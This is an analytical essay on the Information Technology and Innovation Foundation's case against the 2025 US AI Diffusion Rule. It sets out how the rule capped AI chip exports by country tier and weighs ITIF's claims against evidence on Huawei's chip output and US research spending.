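# ITIF's case against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

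## What the rule required and why the government wrote it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank, objected the same day. ITIF (2025) argued that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China risked alienating US partners and strengthening China's position in AI. Companies never had to comply with the rule, because BIS, by then under President Trump, announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind it, two days before the compliance deadline.

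### ITIF and its funders

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it until April 2026. ITIF describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. It openly holds that policy should nearly always favor innovation over restraint and that large companies should compete with relatively few restrictions. A group with those principles would probably dislike a quota on chip exports, whoever its funders were.

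ITIF's spokesman on the Diffusion Rule was Daniel Castro, then vice president and director of its Center for Data Innovation. He became ITIF's president in May 2026, as ITIF had announced in a press release the previous September.

Several of ITIF's donors sell the products that the rule restricted. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Also listed are Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the big cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The list gives no amounts or date, so it doesn't establish who was funding ITIF in January 2025. The donors also disagreed about the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, reported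 that Nvidia had lobbied intensely against it. The chief executive of Anthropic, an AI developer also on the list, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The donations are a reason to check ITIF's claims about markets with some care, but little more.

### Chip controls before 2025

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, until the outputs improve. Training the largest models takes months on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Export controls on AI have therefore mostly restricted chips.

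The published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes the earlier controls. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a license to send the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use them for weapons design, battlefield planning and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and extended the license requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. It also began requiring a license for sales anywhere if the buyer's parent company was based in an arms-embargoed country. Further rules in 2024 included one in October that let approved data centers receive chips without separate licenses and one in December that covered the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

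One case under the 2023 rules strongly influenced the AI Diffusion Rule. The Emirati technology company G42 wanted Nvidia chips, and the US government wanted it to stop relying on Chinese suppliers. After months of talks, G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and the US government granted the licenses. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials liked the result but didn't think they could repeat the process for each country and deal.

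Before the Diffusion Rule, BIS had mostly tried to keep particular buyers from getting even small numbers of chips, but with the rule it set out to regulate large numbers of chips going to almost everyone else.

### How the rule worked

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Under the rule, any chip rated at 4,800 or more needed a license to go anywhere in the world, as did some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Without that extension, it would have had little effect, because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan.

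BIS required a license for everyone, then removed or softened the requirement depending on where the buyer was. This created three groups of countries, which soon became known as tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies in these countries could buy unlimited chips without a license after certifying that they would not pass them on to barred users or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The exemption covered only companies both located and headquartered in first-tier countries, so the German subsidiary of an Emirati firm did not qualify.

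The most restricted group was Macau and some two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licenses for exports to them.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, including India and 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal. A buyer in one of these countries could apply for an ordinary license, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap, a total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027. After that, its policy was to refuse. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could get its cap raised by up to 100 percent. An exception let each small buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license, provided that the exporter shipped directly and notified BIS.

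These numbers mean little until one converts them into chips. The formula, as the law firm Mayer Brown reproduced it in *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS counts trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step is two operations, so the first two terms together are just the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. For Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, that speed is about 989 with 16-bit numbers:

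- H100 rating: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips
- Small-order exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips

The first result agrees with the roughly 50,000 GPUs in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by another law firm, Perkins Coie. The second matches the figure of 1,700 in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 50,000 is a country's total for three years, while the 1,700 is one buyer's yearly allowance and does not count against the country's cap. Because BIS capped computing power, a chip twice as fast would use up twice as much of the cap, so a country could import fewer chips with each new generation.

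Anyone who wanted to build on a larger scale had to become a validated end user, a data-center operator that BIS approves in advance. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that were based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could seek a "universal" authorization to build in any country outside the embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could place no more than 7 percent in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from the middle tier could seek a "national" authorization, one country at a time, with a limit that rose each quarter from early 2025 to the start of 2027.

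| Route for chips going to a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary license | 790 million per country, 2025–27 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary license, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion per country, 2025–27 | up to 99,800 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 rising to 320,000 | No |
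| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's own computing power per country | varies | No |

By 2027, a single approved company could hold more than six times as many chips in a country as all of that country's ordinary licensees combined, and several approved companies could operate there at once. The cap mainly limited buyers who had not gone through vetting. BIS intended this, writing that the caps would encourage companies to qualify.

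To qualify, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and have guards or intrusion sensors in place around the clock. Its server halls could not have windows. It had to screen staff for past work with the Chinese government or military, end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in embargoed countries, and give BIS a full count of its chips twice a year. It needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the first tier. For a national authorization, the operator's government also had to reach an arrangement with Washington.

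BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. The rule required a license to export the weights of any "closed" model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model at the time met that threshold. Companies based in first-tier countries could still store such weights in most of the world if they met the security conditions, but BIS would refuse other companies by default. The rule exempted "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, and any closed model less capable than the best open one. It did not stop foreigners from using American models over the internet.

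BIS published the rule in the *Federal Register* on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when issued, and the agency collects public comment afterward. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, 120 days later, and BIS put off the main data-center security conditions until January 2026. The stated purpose was to let companies study the rule and comment on it. The delay also left the next administration to decide whether to enforce the rule.

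### The government's reasons

To justify the rule, BIS relied on 2024 assessments by the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks. It argued that the amount of computation used to train a model is a reasonable proxy for its capability, while allowing that better measures might emerge. If that is right, the most dangerous models can come only from very large clusters of chips, which are expensive physical objects that a government can count. A model's weights are much harder to contain because a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere, so BIS treated even a single leak as an extreme risk.

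A ban on chip sales to China does little if a Chinese company can buy the same chips through a subsidiary in a country with no controls. BIS wrote that credible public reporting had found companies doing this, though it did not cite a particular report. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials also worried that Chinese users were renting time on chips in foreign data centers, which doesn't require any chips to enter China. Adding countries to the list one by one would always leave others without controls. A worldwide license requirement would at least let the government see who was buying in bulk and where the chips ended up.

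Besides preventing smuggling, the administration wanted the largest clusters to be in the United States and allied countries, where neither a hostile government nor a wavering partner could seize or redirect them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, listed this aim first in the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), saying the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models, the most advanced of their day, in the United States and among close allies. This aim led to the 50 percent floor for American companies and to national limits that BIS set about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the best models to need, which let middle-tier countries build almost anything short of the frontier.

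The White House wanted the rest of the world to have AI that ran "on American rails", a phrase from its fact sheet that Gonzalez (2025) quoted in *Compliance Week*. BIS acknowledged that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would not, and that US developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. It therefore chose to allow chip sales with conditions, as it had with G42. The plan would work only as long as buyers had no better supplier. Officials believed buyers had none, because China was still smuggling in and stockpiling Western chips for its own use, and Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips.

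Finally, the rule offered companies predictability. Once approved, an operator could keep building without negotiating each shipment, and BIS published its limits three years ahead so that companies could plan. It also promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, "as appropriate". This was valuable to cloud companies that had watched the G42 talks drag on, though the Carnegie Endowment warned that the rule was so complex that only competent administration would prevent long licensing delays.

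BIS estimated that the rule would generate 800 additional paperwork submissions, but it gave no figure for the sales that American companies might lose.

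## ITIF's argument in its own terms

ITIF's case against the rule was largely about those lost sales. It made the case in three short texts between January and May 2025.

*Export Controls on AI Chips* is ITIF's most detailed commentary on the rule itself. It appeared on 7 January, six days before BIS released the rule. ITIF was working from a draft, and BIS later changed some of the details. The commentary presents the economic argument, several complaints about how the caps would work, and a narrower alternative. Castro's statement of 13 January repeats the economic argument in a few paragraphs and adds an objection to the controls on model weights and a list of priorities for the next administration.

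By May the Trump administration had taken office and restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, to China. ITIF responded on 5 May, ten days before the Diffusion Rule's compliance deadline, with *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, an article that added evidence about Chinese chipmakers. The title reflects how much ITIF's objections had broadened. In the January commentary, ITIF had called the aim of keeping American chips out of Chinese and Russian military hands "certainly warranted" but criticized the method. Six days later Castro called even the original chip restrictions misguided. In May, ITIF still wanted advanced chips kept from the Chinese military, but it described the whole policy since October 2022 as largely a failure and objected to cutting American firms off from the Chinese market.

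### From lost sales to lost leadership

American companies had a lot to lose. In its commentary, ITIF cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia alone held 70 to 95 percent of the world market for AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computing for AI. At that share, most of the chips denied to a capped country would have been American.

ITIF expected those countries to turn to other suppliers before long. If BIS set Singapore's cap at half of what Singapore could use, it wrote, a foreign competitor would supply the rest and then find it easier to make future sales. In January, ITIF named the Chinese chip designer Biren as one such competitor. In May, it added MetaX, Enflame and above all Huawei, whose next Ascend chips analysts expected to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. It also pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released a highly capable model at a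 fraction of its rivals' cost. ITIF concluded that China did not have to make the best chips if it could make the most affordable ones.

All of this concerns quality and price. To take over the Singaporean order, a Chinese company would also need chips left over after supplying its customers at home, and ITIF gave no production figures in any of the three texts.

Designing a new generation of chips is expensive, and ITIF argued in May that the American market is too small to pay for it, so chipmakers need revenue from abroad. A sale that goes to a Chinese company therefore reduces an American research budget and adds to a Chinese one. Castro went further, writing that every dollar spent on Chinese chips instead of American ones "shifts revenue from U.S. R&D to China". This overstates the effect, since a chipmaker spends only part of each dollar it earns on research. ITIF did not estimate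 how much research funding was at stake under the rule. That November, it published *Decoupling Risks*, in which Long (2025) modeled a complete break with China, rather than caps on other countries, and estimated first-year losses of about $77 billion in sales.

ITIF's last claim was about diplomacy. It expected governments to lobby Washington for higher caps and resent Washington's response, and it thought developing countries with low caps might turn to Chinese firms. If the United States told countries to choose between it and China, ITIF wrote, many would choose China, because only the United States was threatening to cut them off from chips. China and Russia were courting the same countries through an AI alliance within the BRICS group of large emerging economies. ITIF said the alliance would offer members data, models and computing power.

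This claim could hold even for a country that never reached its cap. A government that expected to use only a tenth of its allowance might still object to the cap, particularly if its neighbor had none. But the claim also depends on supply, because a country can turn to China for chips only if China has them to sell.

In the May article ITIF added that controls speed up China's own progress by giving Chinese firms a reason and a market to replace American suppliers. Its main example was Huawei. In 2019 TSMC was making Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and within two years, by 2022, was producing a slightly better version. Those dates put the start of the move around 2020, before the first of the AI chip controls that the article criticizes, so the example shows how Huawei reacted to earlier restrictions. ITIF also cited China's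 national semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The growth fits ITIF's account, but the first fund came eight years before the controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, and the size of the funds doesn't show how much the controls sped up its progress.

### Why weaker chips might be enough

The commentary also gives a technical reason why buyers would accept Chinese chips even if they were worse. GPUs, ITIF wrote, "scale both up and out". Scaling up means making a single machine more powerful, and scaling out means linking more machines together. A company training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips, so it depends on the combined power of the whole group. ITIF concluded that controlling GPUs made little sense when a competitor could reach parity by adding more of the less powerful ones.

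In BIS's units, 10,000 H100s come to about 158 million TPP. A supplier could match that total with 20,000 chips rated at half the H100's TPP, or 40,000 rated at a quarter.

In practice the buyer would need more than that. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so a larger group spends more of its time on communication, and it needs more electricity, space and networking equipment. ITIF acknowledged later in the same commentary that the largest systems require great expertise in networking and cooling and that few companies or countries have the resources to install them. The substitution is easier for a mid-sized data center than for a frontier cluster.

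BIS capped total computing power, which counts two slow chips as equal to one that is twice as fast, so it had already accepted the point that ITIF said it misunderstood. ITIF's real objection was that BIS could limit only American companies' sales, so a country that had reached its cap could keep adding Chinese chips. How many it could get depended on Chinese production.

Arguing against the ban on the H20, ITIF's May article described the chip as comparable in its specifications to the H100, with slightly more memory. That is wrong about computing speed. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with export controls by staying under 4,800 TPP, and the H100's rating is more than three times that limit.

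### Three sellers and one cap

ITIF's best-known example against the caps is a hypothetical country limited to 25,000 GPUs a year, where three American companies each apply to ship 10,000. ITIF asked how the government would decide among them, and whether one company that had contracted to sell all 25,000 would shut out the others before it had delivered anything. It also asked how often the caps would change. In its view, officials would end up managing private companies' sales and picking winners and losers.

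The published rule partly resolves this. Its cap is about 49,900 H100s over three years, so BIS could approve all three applications in the first year and have about 19,900 left. If the same companies placed the same orders a year later, BIS could license one in full, the next would slightly exceed the limit, and the last would get nothing. ITIF's hypothetical cap was looser than the real one, which averages about 16,600 H100s a year.

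It is less clear what BIS would do in that second year. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the online federal code that contains the cap, sets a presumption of approval up to the limit and a policy of denial beyond it, but no method for ranking rival applications. BIS would therefore probably approve applications first come, first served. Officials would not have to choose between companies, but those that filed fastest would have an advantage, and a big order from Nvidia could leave nothing for the smaller American chipmakers that ITIF mentioned, such as Cerebras and Groq.

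The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required each applicant to submit a purchase order or equivalent firm contract for the chips, though the sale could be conditional on the license. Companies therefore couldn't reserve part of a cap for customers they hoped to find. But BIS counted chips against the cap when it licensed them, and a license generally lasted a year, so a company with a large approved order could block its competitors for months before shipping anything. BIS fixed the caps through 2027 and planned to review later ones annually.

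The three companies would also compete for only part of the market, because small orders and sales to validated end users did not count against the cap.

ITIF also argued that a company couldn't tell whether its next shipment would take a country over the cap, because it knows its own sales but not its rivals'. The only remedy ITIF could see was for a government office to review and add up every sale in the industry, including foreign firms' sales, and it considered that too burdensome to work.

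The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to total the computing power in the licenses it granted and post the results online. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* has a "country allocation dashboard" for each country's cap and the amount licensed so far. A seller could check it before making an offer, though it would not show applications that BIS was still considering. The dashboard addresses sellers' uncertainty about how much of a cap is left, but not ITIF's complaint that the existing licensing process, which covered only a few countries, was already unpredictable, expensive and slow.

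### Closed and open weights

In his statement, Castro introduced the objection that the rule controlled closed model weights but not open ones. ITIF argued that American companies with proprietary models would face heavy regulation while foreign competitors avoided it by building on open models. The rule would also do little about the dangers it was meant to address, since anyone can download an open model.

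BIS gave reasons for treating open and closed models differently. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for control, and it judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the large developers had not.

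BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal weights when better ones were free. If an open model caught up with the leading closed ones, the license requirement for those would end. So the burden Castro described would apply only to models better than anything a competitor could download. No model had reached the threshold in January 2025, so the requirement did not yet apply to any.

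Castro's point about risk is harder to answer. If someone published a model above the threshold, with all the dangerous abilities that BIS feared, the rule would not restrict it, and BIS promised only to keep monitoring. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, took the objection further. A developer in a middle-tier country who trained an advanced model on American chips would fall under US controls on the weights unless it published them. The rule thus gave such developers a reason to choose open models, and China was presenting itself as the patron of open models. This is a better argument than Castro's because it holds even if the controls burden no American company.

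### Consultation, and what changed after the draft

ITIF thought the most significant problem might be procedural. BIS had barely consulted industry and was acting in the last days of an administration. It was also issuing an interim final rule, which ITIF said "effectively means 'final'".

Other objectors described the process similarly. Trade groups wrote to the White House on 20 December 2024 in response to "reports" of a coming rule (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule "in secret". Both had commercial reasons to object, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's account does not contradict them. In describing its work over the previous year, the bureau listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and unnamed technical experts, but did not mention consulting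 chipmakers or cloud companies.

ITIF's claim that the rule was effectively final held up less well. ITIF said the draft would take effect 60 days after publication, but the published version allowed 120 days, and BIS accepted comments throughout. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she fully expected the feedback could lead to changes, according to Axios' *Industry takes up arms against chip export controls* (2025). Doubling the time weakens ITIF's complaint that industry had no chance to adapt, though companies would still have been commenting on a finished rule.

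The list of exempt countries also changed. ITIF counted 20, including Poland and Switzerland, but BIS published a list of 18 that omitted both. ITIF's argument does not depend on the higher number. If anything, the change strengthened its case, because two more friendly countries now had caps. ITIF later used the published figure, for example in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025).

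A less obvious but more important difference is that ITIF's January commentary described a single ceiling on each country, which does not fit the published rule. It presented the small-order exception as a set amount for each country, but the published rule sets the amount for each buyer and does not count it toward the country cap. ITIF also discussed the universal authorization for companies such as the big American cloud providers, but not the national authorization for companies from capped countries. The draft may have lacked these provisions, or ITIF may have overlooked them.

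The Singapore example is weakened most, because the commentary presents the cap as a fixed limit on how much computing power Singapore could buy. Singapore's government could have the cap raised by up to 100 percent by giving Washington security assurances, or its data-center companies could apply for their own authorizations. ITIF could still object that these routes were slow and intrusive, and that a Chinese supplier would require neither, but that objection is about the burden of complying.

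### What ITIF would have done instead

ITIF wanted export controls to go back to targeting particular buyers and uses. It argued that the United States had for decades denied specific technologies to specific adversaries, and that BIS was now replacing that approach with a worldwide license requirement. ITIF said the controls should concentrate on stopping China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from using American chips against US security interests. It considered most other uses lawful and argued that American companies should try to win as much of that business as possible.

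ITIF conceded, however, that advanced chips were reaching US competitors through third countries, a problem it called "quite real". A rule against selling to a certain buyer works only if the seller can recognize that buyer. ITIF did not explain in any of the three texts how a narrower system would catch a buyer that used a subsidiary or reseller to hide its identity.

ITIF's most specific proposal was to control frontier clusters, which it put at 100,000 to 400,000 GPUs, and drop the limits on each country's total. It argued that only a few companies and countries could afford such a cluster and that some are visible in satellite images, so the government could watch a small number of dangerous sites and leave the rest alone.

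BIS's limit for national validated end users was similar in size to ITIF's range, reaching 320,000 H100s in 2027. ITIF's version would have been much looser below that level. A country could have bought chips for several data centers of 50,000 GPUs, each as large as the rule's entire country cap, without coming near ITIF's range. Watching the biggest sites would also do little about smuggling, since smugglers can collect chips in small lots from many places.

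ITIF also recommended judging AI systems by what they can do. It argued that some models trained with enormous computing power might be harmless, while a smaller and better one could be dangerous. It had made this case to BIS earlier, about rules requiring developers to report advanced models and clusters. The idea suits models better than chips, because an official deciding on a GPU shipment has no model to test yet. It also fits poorly with the proposal to watch frontier clusters, which are defined by their computing power. BIS had already partly taken this approach for model weights, using common benchmarks to decide which open model was the most capable and so which closed models to exempt.

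In May ITIF added that it wanted to keep one set of controls, those on sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It credited the Biden administration with persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict these sales, especially of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," it wrote. The machines are few and hard to copy. ITIF reported that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was still well behind TSMC.

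ITIF admitted that restrictions on chipmaking equipment cost American and allied toolmakers sales and that China might eventually find ways around some of them. The restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own equipment, and ITIF criticized chip restrictions for creating the same kind of incentive. It accepted the risk for equipment because it expected the machines to remain a bottleneck in the near term. To make up for the lost sales, it wanted Western technology companies to expand in friendly markets across Africa, Europe, Southeast Asia and the Americas. The Diffusion Rule capped AI chip exports to many of the countries in those regions.

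## Where ITIF and the rule's defenders part, and what the evidence shows

### Could Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

ITIF expected a country that reached its cap to buy the rest of its chips from China. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) disliked much of the rule but thought ITIF's prediction was wrong in the short term. In early 2025 he wrote that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and that China made so few AI chips that it would probably supply its own companies first. Biden officials had defended the rule on similar grounds.

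Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has since published estimates of chip output. Huawei's output depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI therefore estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that would support. It then used TPP ratings to convert each company's output to an equivalent number of H100s. The 2026 totals are projections.

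| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, 2026, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

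On these figures, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6 percent at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Other Chinese chipmakers add to China's total, but they compete with Huawei for the same factories and memory. One of them, Cambricon, needed SMIC to take capacity away from other important customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

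Huawei could supply a few capped countries without matching Nvidia. A country's cap averaged about 16,600 H100s a year, so a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could double the supply of five countries at their caps. But the countries with the most to lose needed far more. Harithas reported that Malaysia was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts of data centers by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, that half could run around 1.2 million of them, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. The rule would not have blocked all of this capacity, because approved American cloud companies could have filled some of it.

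Chinese customers also want more chips than Huawei can make. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei had recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. ITIF came close to conceding the point in October 2025, when Rodrigo Balbontin wrote in *Backfire*, its report on US sanctions against Huawei, that the company would not have the scale to meet Chinese demand within the next year.

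Huawei's AI chip exports have been tiny. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips, about 0.13 percent of its expected output for the year. The State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. According to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), a completed sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centers, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. In September 2026 Malaysia was also considering Huawei chips for a $494 million state project meant to keep national data under domestic control, but it had not announced a supplier, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

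Both governments were weighing Huawei's offers more than a year after BIS dropped the caps. ITIF was right that Chinese companies would compete for these markets, but the caps can't explain the governments' interest in Huawei.

### Could buyers make do with more, weaker chips?

Some evidence supports ITIF's argument that a buyer can compensate for weak chips by adding more of them. Huawei sells a system that joins 384 chips through a single high-speed network, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Epoch AI says Huawei is arguably most competitive in such large systems.

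Huawei's next system is supposed to join 8,192 chips. At that size, not every pair of chips can communicate at full speed, so messages between distant chips have to share links that may become congested. Good software can reduce congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. It also helps if the AI model consists of many small "experts", only a few of which work on each piece of text, because the messages between them are short. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the system handles other kinds of work.

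Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are also years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which most AI developers use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers have a strong reason to improve CANN because they can't get enough Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI thinks CANN could eventually become competitive. But a buyer in a capped country would have had to accept the software as it was.

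The forecast ITIF cited in May 2025, that Huawei's chips would be as good as the H100 but cheaper, has also held up poorly. The Ascend 950DT has only about half the H100's computing speed, though its memory bandwidth is similar. At the prices in the table, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar as the 950DT. The two chips are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which can matter more for running a finished model than for training one. If Huawei's 60 percent price increase came on top of the assumed $20,000, the 950DT is worse on that measure too.

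Adding chips also raises the electricity bill. Huawei's Eric Xu has admitted that a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip, and IEEE ComSoc, a communications engineering society, listed power consumption as a drawback of the giant systems he was promoting. The approach also uses more of Huawei's scarce chips. Matching 50,000 H100s would take about 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, nearly a third of the year's supply. Huawei also can't quickly make more to fill an unexpected order. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a silicon wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC.

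The shortage may ease, but probably not within the period that the rule's caps covered. Epoch AI expects Huawei's domestic memory supply to grow quickly through 2030. On optimistic assumptions, it calculated that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, partly because export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. ITIF wanted to keep those controls, but they hold back Chinese production and so make ITIF's prediction about Singapore less likely.

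### A third way for the middle tier

Harithas worried more that several middle-tier countries might rely on neither superpower and build a modest AI stack of their own. They could design specialized chips for a narrow set of industrial tasks, perhaps using RISC-V, an open standard for processor designs, and manufacture them in factories they already had. He acknowledged that most RISC-V projects for AI were at an early stage and would need a lot of money.

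Developers could turn to open models much sooner. A company with too few chips has a good reason to use a model that needs less computing power, and Harithas noted that China was offering good, cheap ones. A country could come to depend on Chinese AI this way without importing any Huawei chips. Huawei's production problems don't weaken this argument, because copying a model costs almost nothing. It is hard to say how much the caps would have increased the use of Chinese models, though, since free models also attract people who have plenty of chips.

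Harithas expected the rule to work in the short term much as the Biden administration intended. Data-center developers borrow heavily and have to make loan payments even if their buildings aren't full. A Malaysian developer waiting for authorization would therefore probably lease its space to an American cloud company that was already authorized. The developer's customers would build their software around American services, and moving to Huawei later would be expensive. ITIF paid little attention to this possibility. If Harithas was right, the caps would have hurt local operators but helped some of the largest American companies abroad.

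Other opponents had more specific complaints than ITIF. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the 7 percent limit on any one middle-tier country. One of its executives wrote a series of increasingly angry blog posts about the rule. Nvidia objected that the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers.

### Do lost sales weaken American research?

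In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher looked for signs that earlier controls had slowed chipmakers' research, as ITIF's argument implies they would. He studied the 30 American and allied companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index, and used their investor calls to determine which ones the controls had affected. He then compared their research and development (R&D) spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

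In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. Over the next two years, R&D grew by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies, while patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at unaffected ones. After the October 2022 controls on AI chips, R&D grew by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at unaffected ones. Schumacher found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

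The 2022 result is less impressive than it looks because, as Schumacher himself suggested, the AI boom may explain it. The controls covered the chips and equipment that AI data centers need, and demand for both soared soon afterward, so the affected companies often had the fastest-growing markets. They may have increased R&D by 68 percent despite losing sales in China, and might have spent even more without the controls. Schumacher did not study revenue, and patent data for the later period was not yet available. He also pointed to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on US export controls since 1997, which found falls in stock prices, bank lending, profitability and employment.

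*Backfire*, one of two reports ITIF published in late 2025, estimated that restrictions on Huawei had cost American companies at least $33 billion in sales from 2021 through 2024. Before the restrictions, Huawei spent about a third of its operating costs on American suppliers. The government doesn't publish the export licenses it grants, so ITIF assumed that American suppliers kept 15 percent afterward, although anecdotal evidence suggested only 5 to 10 percent. It then modeled four scenarios without the restrictions, varying how fast Huawei would have grown and whether it would have moved away from American suppliers anyway.

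The estimate can be roughly right without contradicting Schumacher. It works out to about $8 billion a year, or 2.6 percent of American chip companies' 2024 revenue, and some of the lost sales were of software and other products. A growing industry could lose that much in sales and still spend more on research.

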